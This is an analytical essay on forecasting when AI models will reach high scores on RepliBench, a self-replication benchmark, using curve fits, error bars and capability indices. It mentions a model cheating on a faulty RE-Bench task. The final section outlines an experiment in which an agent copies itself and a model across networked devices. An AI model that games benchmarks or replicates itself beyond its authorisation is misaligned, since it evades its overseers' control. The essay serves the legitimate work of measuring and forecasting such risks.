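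In Krakauer's fits to other benchmarks, the best logistic curve levels off at 94% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and at 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A forecaster using these curves would conclude that models will never reach 95% on either benchmark. For the programming test HumanEval, the best curve has a ceiling of 104%, which is an impossible score. None of these ceilings is precise, because each benchmark has only 7 to 10 record scores.

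### The dispute over RE-Bench

The best-documented argument about a ceiling concerns RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of 1 means matching an expert's reference solution, and better solutions score higher, so nobody knows the maximum.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used RE-Bench for AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. One of their two models starts from the date when an AI scores 1.5, which they took to be about the level of the best human. The best score at the time was roughly 0.6. They left out two of the seven tasks because of scoring faults that let models succeed at one by luck and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheat at the other. Faulty tasks can raise scores as well as lower them.

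They then fitted a logistic curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling normally distributed around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. They wrote that the choice of ceiling didn't affect the forecast much, since shifting it by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal refitted the data without fixing the ceiling and got a curve that had already almost levelled off, far below 1.5. titotal didn't believe this result either, and offered it as proof that nobody can estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve from data that end before the bend. titotal thought Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed their ceiling of 2.0. Their check on the ceiling was also too narrow, because they tried only values well above the threshold of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the model would never have reached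 that threshold.

The forecasters replied that the ceiling should be the highest score they believe is achievable. They saw no reason to give weight to a fit that levels off at 0.5 when reference solutions already score 1.0. They accepted that the ceiling of 2.0 was an estimate, but thought an estimate was better than no fit at all. In December 2025 they added the words "within this range" to their claim that the ceiling made little difference.

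The forecasters have the better argument about the free fit, because people had already achieved scores that it ruled out, and a forecaster should use that information. Later results also support them. In the METR test runs that Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 45% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. These are pass-or-fail results on a different scale, so they don't show whether any model has reached 1.5, but they are hard to reconcile with scores having levelled off in early 2025.

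titotal is right about the sensitivity, though. Estimates from the RE-Bench paper, which Lifland and Jurkovic cite, put the average achievable maximum at 1.67. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used that number as their ceiling. With a ceiling of 2.0, a score of 1.5 is three quarters of the way up, where the curve is still fairly steep. With 1.67, it is 90% of the way up. Measured in log-odds, the distance from 0.6 to 1.5 is then about 40% longer, and the date moves back accordingly unless the slope is also steeper. The normal distribution that Lifland and Jurkovic chose gives only about a 2% chance that the ceiling is below 1.5, so the possibility of never reaching the threshold hardly affected their result.

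titotal also found that the fitted date never entered the simulation. The forecasters had typed in their own ranges instead: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic, each as an 80% interval. Lifland told titotal that the fit had informed these ranges. Adjusting a fit by judgement is reasonable when the data are this thin, but readers need to know which of the two produced the date. A disclaimer that the forecasters added in December 2025 states that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

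The median forecast from 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a score of 1.5 be first reached in RE-Bench?* (2025) was 31 March 2027, a little later than the date projected with the logistic curve.

### The case for each curve

The right shape depends largely on how the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose that models' underlying ability grows steadily and that they succeed at each task once their ability passes a certain level. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the score rises in a straight line until models succeed at all of them. If most tasks are of medium difficulty, with a few very easy and a few very hard, the score follows an S-curve. With a long tail of very hard tasks, the score levels off more gradually, as in the Gompertz fit.

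The models' uneven results across RepliBench's four domains favour an S-curve, because the remaining tasks are mostly the harder ones. The benchmark's design is less informative. Its graded task variants suggest some spread in difficulty, but nobody designed them to be evenly spaced.

Straight lines predict benchmark scores fairly well over short periods. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares ways of predicting the next period's benchmark results from earlier ones. In its monthly forecasts, repeating the last result gave about a fifth less error than using a historical average, and linear extrapolation did better still. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) also fits a straight line to benchmark scores, but it extends the line by only 30 days and gives the result a weight of 20% because even short projections are uncertain. A straight line takes more than nine months to rise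 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 68% to 90%, and the evidence from short-range forecasts offers little support for extending it that far.

Krakauer's comparison is more relevant here because it covers whole benchmark histories up to December 2025. It finds that neither shape is right for benchmarks in general. It scores each curve with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how closely the curve fits and adds a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the straight line fits clearly better, scoring 36.0 against 43.5 for the logistic curve. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic leads by a wider margin, with 16.7 against 29.6. On the other three benchmarks, the best and worst curves are within about two points of each other, which is too small a gap to choose between them.

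A line can also fit well by accident, if ability speeds up just as the benchmark starts to run out of easy tasks. This may have happened in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures, including one built from mathematics benchmarks, when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and their trend was two to three times as steep as that of other models.

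Four of the five RepliBench records are from models released before the first reasoning model came out in September 2024. If progress in replication skills sped up as it did in mathematics, every date in the tables above is too late. Doubling the slope of the logistic from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score onwards would move the date for a 90% score from June 2026 to October 2025. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may be limited to areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Much of RepliBench is programming and system administration, but it also includes persuading people and passing identity checks.

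For a threshold of 90% or more, an S-curve is the better default. A straight line is simpler, but that stops being an advantage near the maximum score, where scores have to stop rising. However, the S-curve gives a range of dates because its ceiling and the length of its upper tail are uncertain.

### What data would separate the curves

The usual test is to hide the latest scores, fit each curve to the earlier ones and see which predicts the hidden scores best. Epoch AI did this with eight types of curve, adding one observation at a time and judging each curve by its errors over the following six months. Only a very small version of this test is possible for RepliBench. Fitted to the first four records, the line predicts 75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the logistic 76% and the Gompertz curve 71.5%. The actual score was 68%. The Gompertz curve, the slowest of the three, came closest, but one prediction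 from each curve isn't enough to choose between them.

More scores don't help us choose between curves if they all come from the range where the curves agree. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's far larger set of results, and all four fit about equally well. But they give different dates for when models can do tasks that take a human 125 years. Steady exponential growth gives an average estimate of July 2032 and accelerating growth gives December 2029, while a curve that levels off almost never reaches that level.

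On RepliBench, the three curves' predictions have only recently differed enough to test. For a record model released in late August 2025, the straight line gives 83%, the logistic 81% and the Gompertz curve 77%, and a typical miss of four points would make these hard to tell apart. For one released in mid-May 2026, they give 100%, 91% and 86%. Forecasters would therefore learn more about the curve's shape from one well-elicited score for a strong 2026 model than from all the 2025 scores. A score near 86% wouldn't prove that the Gompertz curve is right, since a logistic with a ceiling in the low nineties would give almost the same number.

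Results for individual tasks would help with the ceiling. If the remaining failures are spread thinly over many tasks, with models succeeding at each some of the time, scores can probably keep rising. If a handful of tasks stay at zero for every model, someone should check whether they are possible at all, for instance by having skilled people complete them in the same test environment. Epoch AI shows what to do with the answer. For one benchmark with known limits, it rescales each score as

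adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (highest possible score − guessing rate)

so that 100% means everything that is achievable. On a version of RepliBench with a guessing rate of zero and a true maximum of 94%, a raw score of 90% would become 96%. A threshold of 95% on the adjusted scale would then correspond to a raw score of 89%, and a date that "never comes" would turn back into one that a forecaster can estimate.

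## Which scores go into the fit, and how uncertain the date is

The choice of scores can move the date as much as the choice of curve. TakeOverBench's *Self-proliferation* page lists seven models, and the curves fitted above use only the five that set a record. If the other two, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, are added, the straight line reaches 95% in April 2027 instead of February 2026, and the logistic curve reaches it in April 2028 instead of December 2026.

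### All models or only the record models

With all seven models, least squares gives

score = 20.27 + 17.04t

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −1.446 + 0.819t

The line now rises 17 points a year instead of 24, and its typical miss grows from 3.9 points to 10.5. Most of the change comes from o3-mini, a small, cheap model that scored 37% when the record was 60%. If the forecaster keeps o1 but leaves out o3-mini, the line reaches 95% in June 2026, so o3-mini accounts for almost ten of the fourteen months' delay.

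The fit to all seven models estimates when a typical tested model will score 95%, while the fit to record models estimates when the best one will. The seven-model line gives 58% for late February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had just scored 68%. For a dangerous ability, the first model to have it matters most, so the record models are the better choice. The seven-model fit also depends on which models AISI happened to test, and five more small models would have made its projected date even later without changing the best model's score.

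*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also fits its trend only to models that were state of the art at release. Forecasting when the ability will be cheap and widespread requires a different trend, fitted only to small models.

However, using only record models makes progress look more regular than it was. It leaves out every model that fell short of the record, so the remaining scores can only go up.

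### Where the trend starts

Someone who thinks progress has slowed might use only the last two record models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A straight line through their scores rises less than 12 points a year and reaches 95% in June 2027. A logistic curve through the same two scores doesn't reach 95% until June 2029.

A line through only two points has a very unstable slope. The line would reach 95% in November 2026 if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 70% instead of 68%, and in June 2028 if it had scored 66%. The previous pair of records, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out only five weeks apart. A line through them reaches 95% in October 2024, but four months after that date the best score was 68%.

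With the last three records, the line gives July 2026 and the logistic November 2027.

A short window makes sense when the pace has really changed, as in AISI's estimates for cyber tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Two later models beat that trend too, but AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

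Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) faced the same choice in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons. Extrapolating their trend since 2019 gave a date of about mid-2029 for AI that can do month-long software tasks. Extrapolating the trend from 2024 and 2025 alone gave a date around 2027, but they had little confidence in it because it rested on seven models. The apparent slowdown on RepliBench rests on only two, which is too little evidence to set aside the longer trend.

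### Which tasks count

AISI published only bounds on the scores for the second series, the 11 evaluations in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Scores were under 5% in early 2023 and over 60% by summer 2025. If they were exactly 5% on GPT-4's release date and exactly 60% in mid-July 2025, the line reaches 95% in January 2027 and the logistic reaches it in April 2027. Both reach 90% in October 2026.

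If the curve is right, both bounds make these dates too late. A lower starting score means a steeper rise, and a higher final score means both a steeper rise and less distance to cover. Starting from 2% instead of 5% moves the logistic's 95% date from April 2027 to December 2026. The word "summer" is also imprecise. Moving the 60% score from the beginning of June to the end of August moves the line's date from October 2026 to March 2027.

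These dates are later than those the same curves give for the five record models, although both series rose by about 24 percentage points a year. The second series started much lower and uses average success rates, so the difference can't be attributed to the tasks alone.

METR's data better isolate the effect of the tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, replaced or corrected some tasks, and re-estimated time horizons with the same statistical method. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which shortens the time for a tenfold increase in time horizon from about 18 months to about 14. The models and the testing software also changed somewhat, but METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

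A few tasks can noticeably change a model's measured time horizon. In a later analysis, METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, and Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did unusually well.

### Three scores from the same runs

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 68% on TakeOverBench. AISI's announcement uses a different measure, the share of task families with a pass@10 above 50%, and on that measure the model scores 75%, or 45% on the hardest variants. A forecast of when models will reach 90% therefore starts from 68%, 75% or 45%, depending on which score it uses.

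A made-up benchmark shows how far apart the dates can be. It has 20 task families, evenly spaced in difficulty on the log-odds scale. On each attempt, an agent has an even chance at a task of middling difficulty, about a 95% chance at the easiest and about 5% at the hardest. If attempts are independent, the agent scores:

- 50% by average success
- 90% by pass@10
- 95% by the share of families with a pass@10 above 50%, which is 19 of the 20

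If the agent's odds of success on every task then triple each year, its average success rate reaches 90% after two years and eleven months. The other two measures have already reached 90%. The share of families is the most lenient of the three because a family counts in full once the agent succeeds on about 7% of attempts.

Gaps this large occur on real benchmarks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts averaged 18%. The best model on that stricter measure, Claude Opus 5, reached 48%. A forecaster predicting when models will reach 90% would find that they already have on the first measure but not on the second.

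The scoring rule can also change which models count as record models. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success and second by the chance of succeeding every time.

Requiring higher reliability can make the projected date later even if progress is equally fast. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% reliability doubled about as quickly as those at 50%, but were four to six times shorter. At that pace, models reach a given task length at 80% reliability 13 to 17 months after they reach it at 50%.

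*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against treating today's pass@10 as a forecast of later models' average success, because pass@k describes repeated attempts by the present model and neither predicts nor limits what further training will achieve. Estimates of pass@10 are also rough when testers make few attempts. With ten attempts per task, the estimate is 100% for a task with any success and 0% for one with none, so a task with a true success rate of 7% per attempt comes out as 100% about half the time.

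### How far off a score can be

For the Trends Report, AISI ran each task ten times per model. On a benchmark of 86 tasks, that would be 860 attempts, but they would provide much less information than 860 independent ones, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that in METR's data, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If outcomes depended only on the length of the task, that would happen in about 60% of cases.

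*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual correction. With n attempts per task and a correlation ρ between them, the number of independent attempts is the total divided by

1 + ρ(n − 1)

If success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the tasks, ρ is one third. The divisor is then 4, so the 860 attempts give as much information as 215 independent ones.

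More attempts soon stop helping. For the same spread of difficulty, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how the variance of the average score shrinks with K attempts per task:

variance with K attempts = variance with one attempt × (1 + 2/K) / 3

Ten attempts bring it down to 40%, but more attempts can't bring it below 33%, because the remainder comes from the choice of tasks.

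How much of this error matters depends on the question. For a benchmark of 86 tasks with ten attempts each, and difficulty spread as in Miller's example, the standard errors are:

| What the score should stand for | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Success on exactly these 86 tasks | 1.4 points |
| Success on similar tasks, if every task is independent | 3.4 points |
| Success on similar tasks, if all tasks in a family are equally hard | 6.6 points |

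The first row is enough to forecast when a model will score 95% on RepliBench itself, but a forecast about replication skills in general needs one of the other rows. RepliBench's task families probably put it somewhere between the two. AISI's Trends Report calculates its error bars as if every task were independent. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another.

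The usual corrections are unreliable on a benchmark this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against standard error bars with fewer than a few hundred data points. *GYROval* sets a minimum of about 50 groups for group-based corrections, but RepliBench has 20 families.

Because every model takes the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises all their scores together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of their trend than in any one model's time horizon. A crossing date depends on the level as well as the slope, so the shared error still affects it. Lowering all five record scores by 6.6 points would make the straight line cross more than three months later.

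The choice of scaffold adds an error that more tasks or attempts can't reduce. AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold for cyber tasks and raised the same model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. If similar work had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's RepliBench score from 68% to 78% and left the older scores alone, the projected date for a 95% score would move from February 2026 to October 2025 with the linear fit, and from December 2026 to July 2026 with the logistic fit. Changing scaffolds also doesn't affect all models equally. When METR moved to new testing software, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on the old tasks, while the other three models it compared showed no significant difference.

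The dates assigned to models can also bias the trend. Where AISI plotted a later version of a model at the original release date, the early scores may be too high for their dates, which would make the trend look slower than it is.

### Putting an interval on the date

METR turns these errors into an interval for the crossing date by resampling, a method called the bootstrap. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each task. It then recalculates every model's result, fits the trend again and records the crossing date. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 80% of the dates form an 80% interval. Resampling the models in the same way shows how much the date depends on which models were released.

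The interval around a projected date reflects only the uncertainty in what the forecaster resamples. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects METR's time horizons, resamples models 10,000 times and notes that its ranges leave out the uncertainty in METR's tasks. TakeOverBench gives one number per model, so anyone projecting from its scores can resample the models but not the tasks.

Resampling is crude with five models because it can produce only 126 different samples, and five of those contain a single model repeated five times, which is not enough to determine a line. A simpler check is to leave out one record model at a time. The date when the line reaches 95% then ranges from December 2025 to May 2026, and the date for the logistic curve ranges from August 2026 to July 2027.

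There is also a textbook formula. The standard error of a crossing date T is approximately

(s / b) × √(1/n + (T − m)² / S)

Here s is the scatter of the scores around the line, b is the slope, n is the number of models, m is their average release date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from m. The error grows as T moves further beyond the data. For an S-curve, the forecaster applies the formula on the scale where the curve is straight. The intervals in the table below come from Fieller's method, a more exact version that allows for the uncertainty in the slope and so extends further on the late side. Both methods assume that the models scatter independently around the curve, which is doubtful when several models come from the same company.

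A line fitted to the five record models gives an 80% interval of October 2025 to August 2026, which excludes the logistic's estimate of December 2026. The logistic's interval starts in May 2026, so it excludes the line's estimate of February 2026. Each interval assumes that its curve is right, and resampling can't correct for this because every round fits the same kind of curve. A forecaster could choose a curve at random in each round, but would have to judge how often to use each one. Even METR's interval of about two years for month-long tasks leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues consider the larger part of their uncertainty.

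With all seven models, the line's interval runs from April 2026 to February 2030. It is much wider than with only the record models, mainly because o3-mini is far from the trend. The record models' intervals are somewhat too narrow, since choosing only records removes that kind of scatter.

For the best model's score, the most defensible single row is the logistic curve fitted to all five records, and the dates from the 11-evaluation series fall within its interval. The range of dates across the rows is a better guide to the uncertainty than any one interval.

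| Scores used | Curve | 90% | 95% | 80% interval for the 95% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five record models | Line | December 2025 | February 2026 | October 2025 to August 2026 |
| Five record models | Logistic | April 2026 | December 2026 | May 2026 to December 2027 |
| Five record models | Gompertz | November 2026 | November 2027 | April 2027 to October 2028 |
| All seven models | Line | December 2026 | April 2027 | April 2026 to February 2030 |
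| All seven models | Logistic | May 2027 | April 2028 | December 2026 to August 2031 |
| Last three record models | Line | April 2026 | July 2026 | too few models |
| Last three record models | Logistic | December 2026 | November 2027 | too few models |
| Last two record models | Line | January 2027 | June 2027 | too few models |
| Last two record models | Logistic | December 2027 | June 2029 | too few models |
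| AISI's 11 evaluations, from 5% to 60% | Line | October 2026 | January 2027 | too few models |
| AISI's 11 evaluations, from 5% to 60% | Logistic | October 2026 | April 2027 | too few models |

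## Projecting through a general measure of capability

RepliBench has public scores for only seven models, the newest from February 2025. Other benchmarks cover well over a hundred models, including some released in the past few weeks. Two-step projection uses those results. The forecaster extends the trend of a general measure of capability, then converts the projected capability into a score on the benchmark of interest.

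The usual version consists of two straight lines:

capability = c × date + d

ln(p/(1 − p)) = e × capability + f

Substituting the first into the second gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (e × c) × date + (e × d + f)

This is a logistic curve in time, the same shape as in a direct projection, so the method doesn't remove the uncertainty about ceilings and long tails. But it uses more data to estimate the slope, because the forecaster can estimate c from every model with a capability score, and e from every model tested on the benchmark, including weak ones. In the direct fits, o3-mini delayed the projected date because it was weak for its release date. It should not do so in a two-step fit, as long as its general capability is equally low. The forecaster can also use the method to predict how a 2026 model would do on RepliBench before anyone has run the test.

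But this method requires the forecaster to assume that replication skills rise and fall with general capability. Anthropic's October 2026 projection for small models depends on the same assumption.

### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it, and predicts the score either directly or through one of two general measures of capability. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other is the first principal component of several benchmarks, which is the weighted combination of their scores that best captures the differences between models.

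They backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for record models, in percentage points:

| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
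|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When forecasts start from the release date, both general measures beat the direct route by 3 or 4 points in the backtest. That advantage is based on few record models, and some of the test windows covered only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about projections a year or more ahead.

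For their real forecast, they used release date to predict Elo rating, then Elo rating to predict score. They chose this method, although it had come second, because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component. A weakness of Elo is that a rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool.

Their main target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for an agent to fix. They ran 17 models in a simple scaffold to get a low-elicitation series. For a high-elicitation series, they added the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their scaffold and 62% in the best public one. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation.

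The best models scored a little above 80% by then. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and the same model scored about 74% with a minimal scaffold on the benchmark's own leaderboard. The high forecast was about 6 points too high, and the low one was about 20 points too low.

The low forecast's 20-point error amounts to a delay of about a year. Its curve rises from 54% in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028, so it would not have reached Opus 4.5's score of 74% until November 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because almost all their data came from before reasoning models. They had also expected the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds to stay at 33 points, but it shrank to about 7 because newer models needed much less help.

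The high forecast also did well on its date for reaching 90%. More than a year ahead, it put that date at March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, although only selected organisations could use that model.

Both forecasts used the same trend in Elo ratings. Their dates for 90% differed by almost two years because of the second step, in which the forecasters had to choose which scores to predict from capability. Pimpale and colleagues had even less data for RE-Bench, with results for only eight models. They expected a score of 1, the expert baseline, around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. RepliBench has results for seven models, one fewer than they had, and a well-measured capability trend can't make up for so little data in the second step.

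### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most forecasters who want a general measure now use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes as a basket of more than 40 benchmarks. A plain average wouldn't work because no model has been run on every benchmark. Old benchmarks are so easy that they can't distinguish new models from one another, and old models would score close to zero on new benchmarks.

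Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, solved this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%. With a smaller α, the score climbs more slowly as capability increases.

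Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Suppose model A was tested on an easy benchmark, model B on a hard one, and several other models on both. Those other models' scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which puts A and B on one scale. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so they set both by reference to WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. The public index uses the same method but numbers its scale differently.

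On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The equation has no time term, yet the capability of record-setting models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This steady rise is the index's main attraction for forecasters. A benchmark score must flatten near 100%, but the index can keep rising as long as people add harder benchmarks.

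The equation treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It predicts scores fairly well on most benchmarks with plenty of data, accounting on average for 71% of the variation on those with more than 25 scores. Some companies' models consistently deviate from its predictions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A benchmark that relies heavily on command-line work, as RepliBench does, could easily favour some companies' models.

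### A two-step projection for RepliBench

Ho and colleagues list capabilities for six of the seven models with RepliBench scores, all except GPT-3.5. That is enough to try the second step. Using only the four record models among them, least squares on the log-odds gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2.405 × (C − 1.828)

With all six models, it gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.725 × (C − 2.050)

| Model | Capability | RepliBench score | Fit to four record models | Fit to all six |
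|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 28% | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 60% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 68% | 72% | 53% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 52% | 75% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 2.29 | 37% | 75% | 54% |

The last three models have almost the same general capability, but their RepliBench scores are 68%, 52% and 37%. Across all six models, general capability accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the log-odds of their scores.

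Allowing for capability was supposed to bring o3-mini into line with the other models, but it doesn't, because o3-mini's capability isn't low on Epoch AI's scale. Ho and colleagues' estimates for the three newest models assume settings that let them reason at length, and AISI may have used settings that allowed less reasoning. That could explain part of the gap, but for o3-mini's 37% to lie on the steeper curve, it would have to be about as capable as GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The refusals and incomplete solutions that AISI saw in its tests are a more likely explanation, along with real differences in skill.

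To get a date, the forecaster adds the trend in capability. Starting from GPT-5's 2.65 in August 2025 and rising by 0.55 units a year:

| Second step fitted to | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Four record models | October 2025 | May 2026 |
| All six models | January 2030 | November 2031 |

The choice of models for the second step moves the projected date for a 95% score by more than five years. Uncertainty in the capability trend has little effect in comparison. With the record models, the date stays between March and June 2026 over the trend's whole 95% interval.

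Pimpale and colleagues fitted their second step to all models because they expected the relationship between capability and score to be the same for leading models as for the rest. This is doubtful for RepliBench. The fit to all six models predicts 53% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 points below its actual score, and only 72% for a model on the capability trend in November 2026. Palisade's end-to-end tests of Claude models in 2026 make such slow progress look unlikely. The fit to record models predicts 97% for the same hypothetical model, but it uses only four data points, and choosing models by their high scores selects those that did unusually well for their capability. It predicts the best model's score better only if future record models are also unusually good at these tasks.

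The four-record version projects a score of 95% about seven months earlier than the direct logistic fit, which gave December 2026. This is a modest reason to move the date earlier, but it isn't independent evidence, because all four RepliBench scores are also in the direct fit.

### When the slope changes

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the public index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one, which is about four months of progress at that rate.

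Whether progress has sped up depends on which models are counted. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much Anthropic's AI systems speed up the company's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The estimate includes internal models, and thezvi concedes that released models alone could still be read as showing steady progress apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos.

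If the pace changes by a factor k on date s, a projected date T becomes

new date = s + (T − s) / k

Applied to the two-step projections for a 95% score, with the change in October 2025:

| Pace since October 2025 | Fit to four record models | Fit to all six |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | May 2026 | November 2031 |
| 1.3 times | March 2026 | June 2030 |
| 2 times | January 2026 | October 2028 |
| 3 times | December 2025 | October 2027 |

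A change of slope has little effect on the forecast date for a threshold that models are about to reach, but it can bring the date for a distant threshold forward by years. Errors in measuring the slope also shift the forecasts for distant thresholds the most.

The doubled pace applies to Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. A forecast about released models should use the slope for released models, at least until those models improve at the faster pace.

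### METR's time horizon

The main alternative to the index is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on software tasks and fitting a logistic curve to the model's success against the logarithm of the human time. A time horizon is easier to understand than an index score because it is measured in minutes or hours.

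METR's estimate from early 2026 puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, which means the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year. The index gives a similar pace. Ho and colleagues found that the two measures are related by

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

and that capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A rise of 0.55 units therefore multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, a doubling about every four months.

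The formula also converts a time horizon into a RepliBench score. In the fit to record models, a score of 95% corresponds to a time horizon of about 13 hours. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so that model should have scored just under 95%. In the fit to all six models, it should have scored 67%. Changing the intermediate measure therefore doesn't remove the large disagreement, which still comes from the second step, converting that measure into a RepliBench score.

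The longest time horizons have become difficult to measure. When METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, thezvi wrote in *AI #148* that METR was going to need longer tasks. METR has few tasks at the top of the range, so a handful of results can determine a model's score. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped by the equivalent of about three months of progress at METR's doubling time.

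METR's tasks also come from software work, while RepliBench includes tasks, such as passing an identity check, that have little to do with how long a program takes to write. A broad index at least covers other kinds of ability, and it is less sensitive to any single set of tasks. When Ho and colleagues predicted time horizons from individual benchmarks, the typical benchmark with enough data explained 62% of the variation, but SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench did worse than guessing the average. Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between LiveBench scores and success in the Fudan replication experiments, so a benchmark can apparently predict one practical ability fairly well while failing to predict another.

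### Anthropic's study of small models

The most prominent recent projection in this field, by Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, uses a general measure of capability and no replication trend. In October 2026 they studied whether AI models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices. The models would have to be small, because these devices have little memory.

The researchers first tested whether a small model could set up another model on unfamiliar hardware. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from small circuit boards to Macs and servers. In a separate experiment, they connected 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the boxes produced 0.39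 tokens (word fragments) per second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds.

The end-to-end test used a network of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The researchers placed an agent on one device and deliberately left the others open to access. The agent had to find the next device, copy the files over, get a model running there and start the next agent. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, completed the sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed the process.

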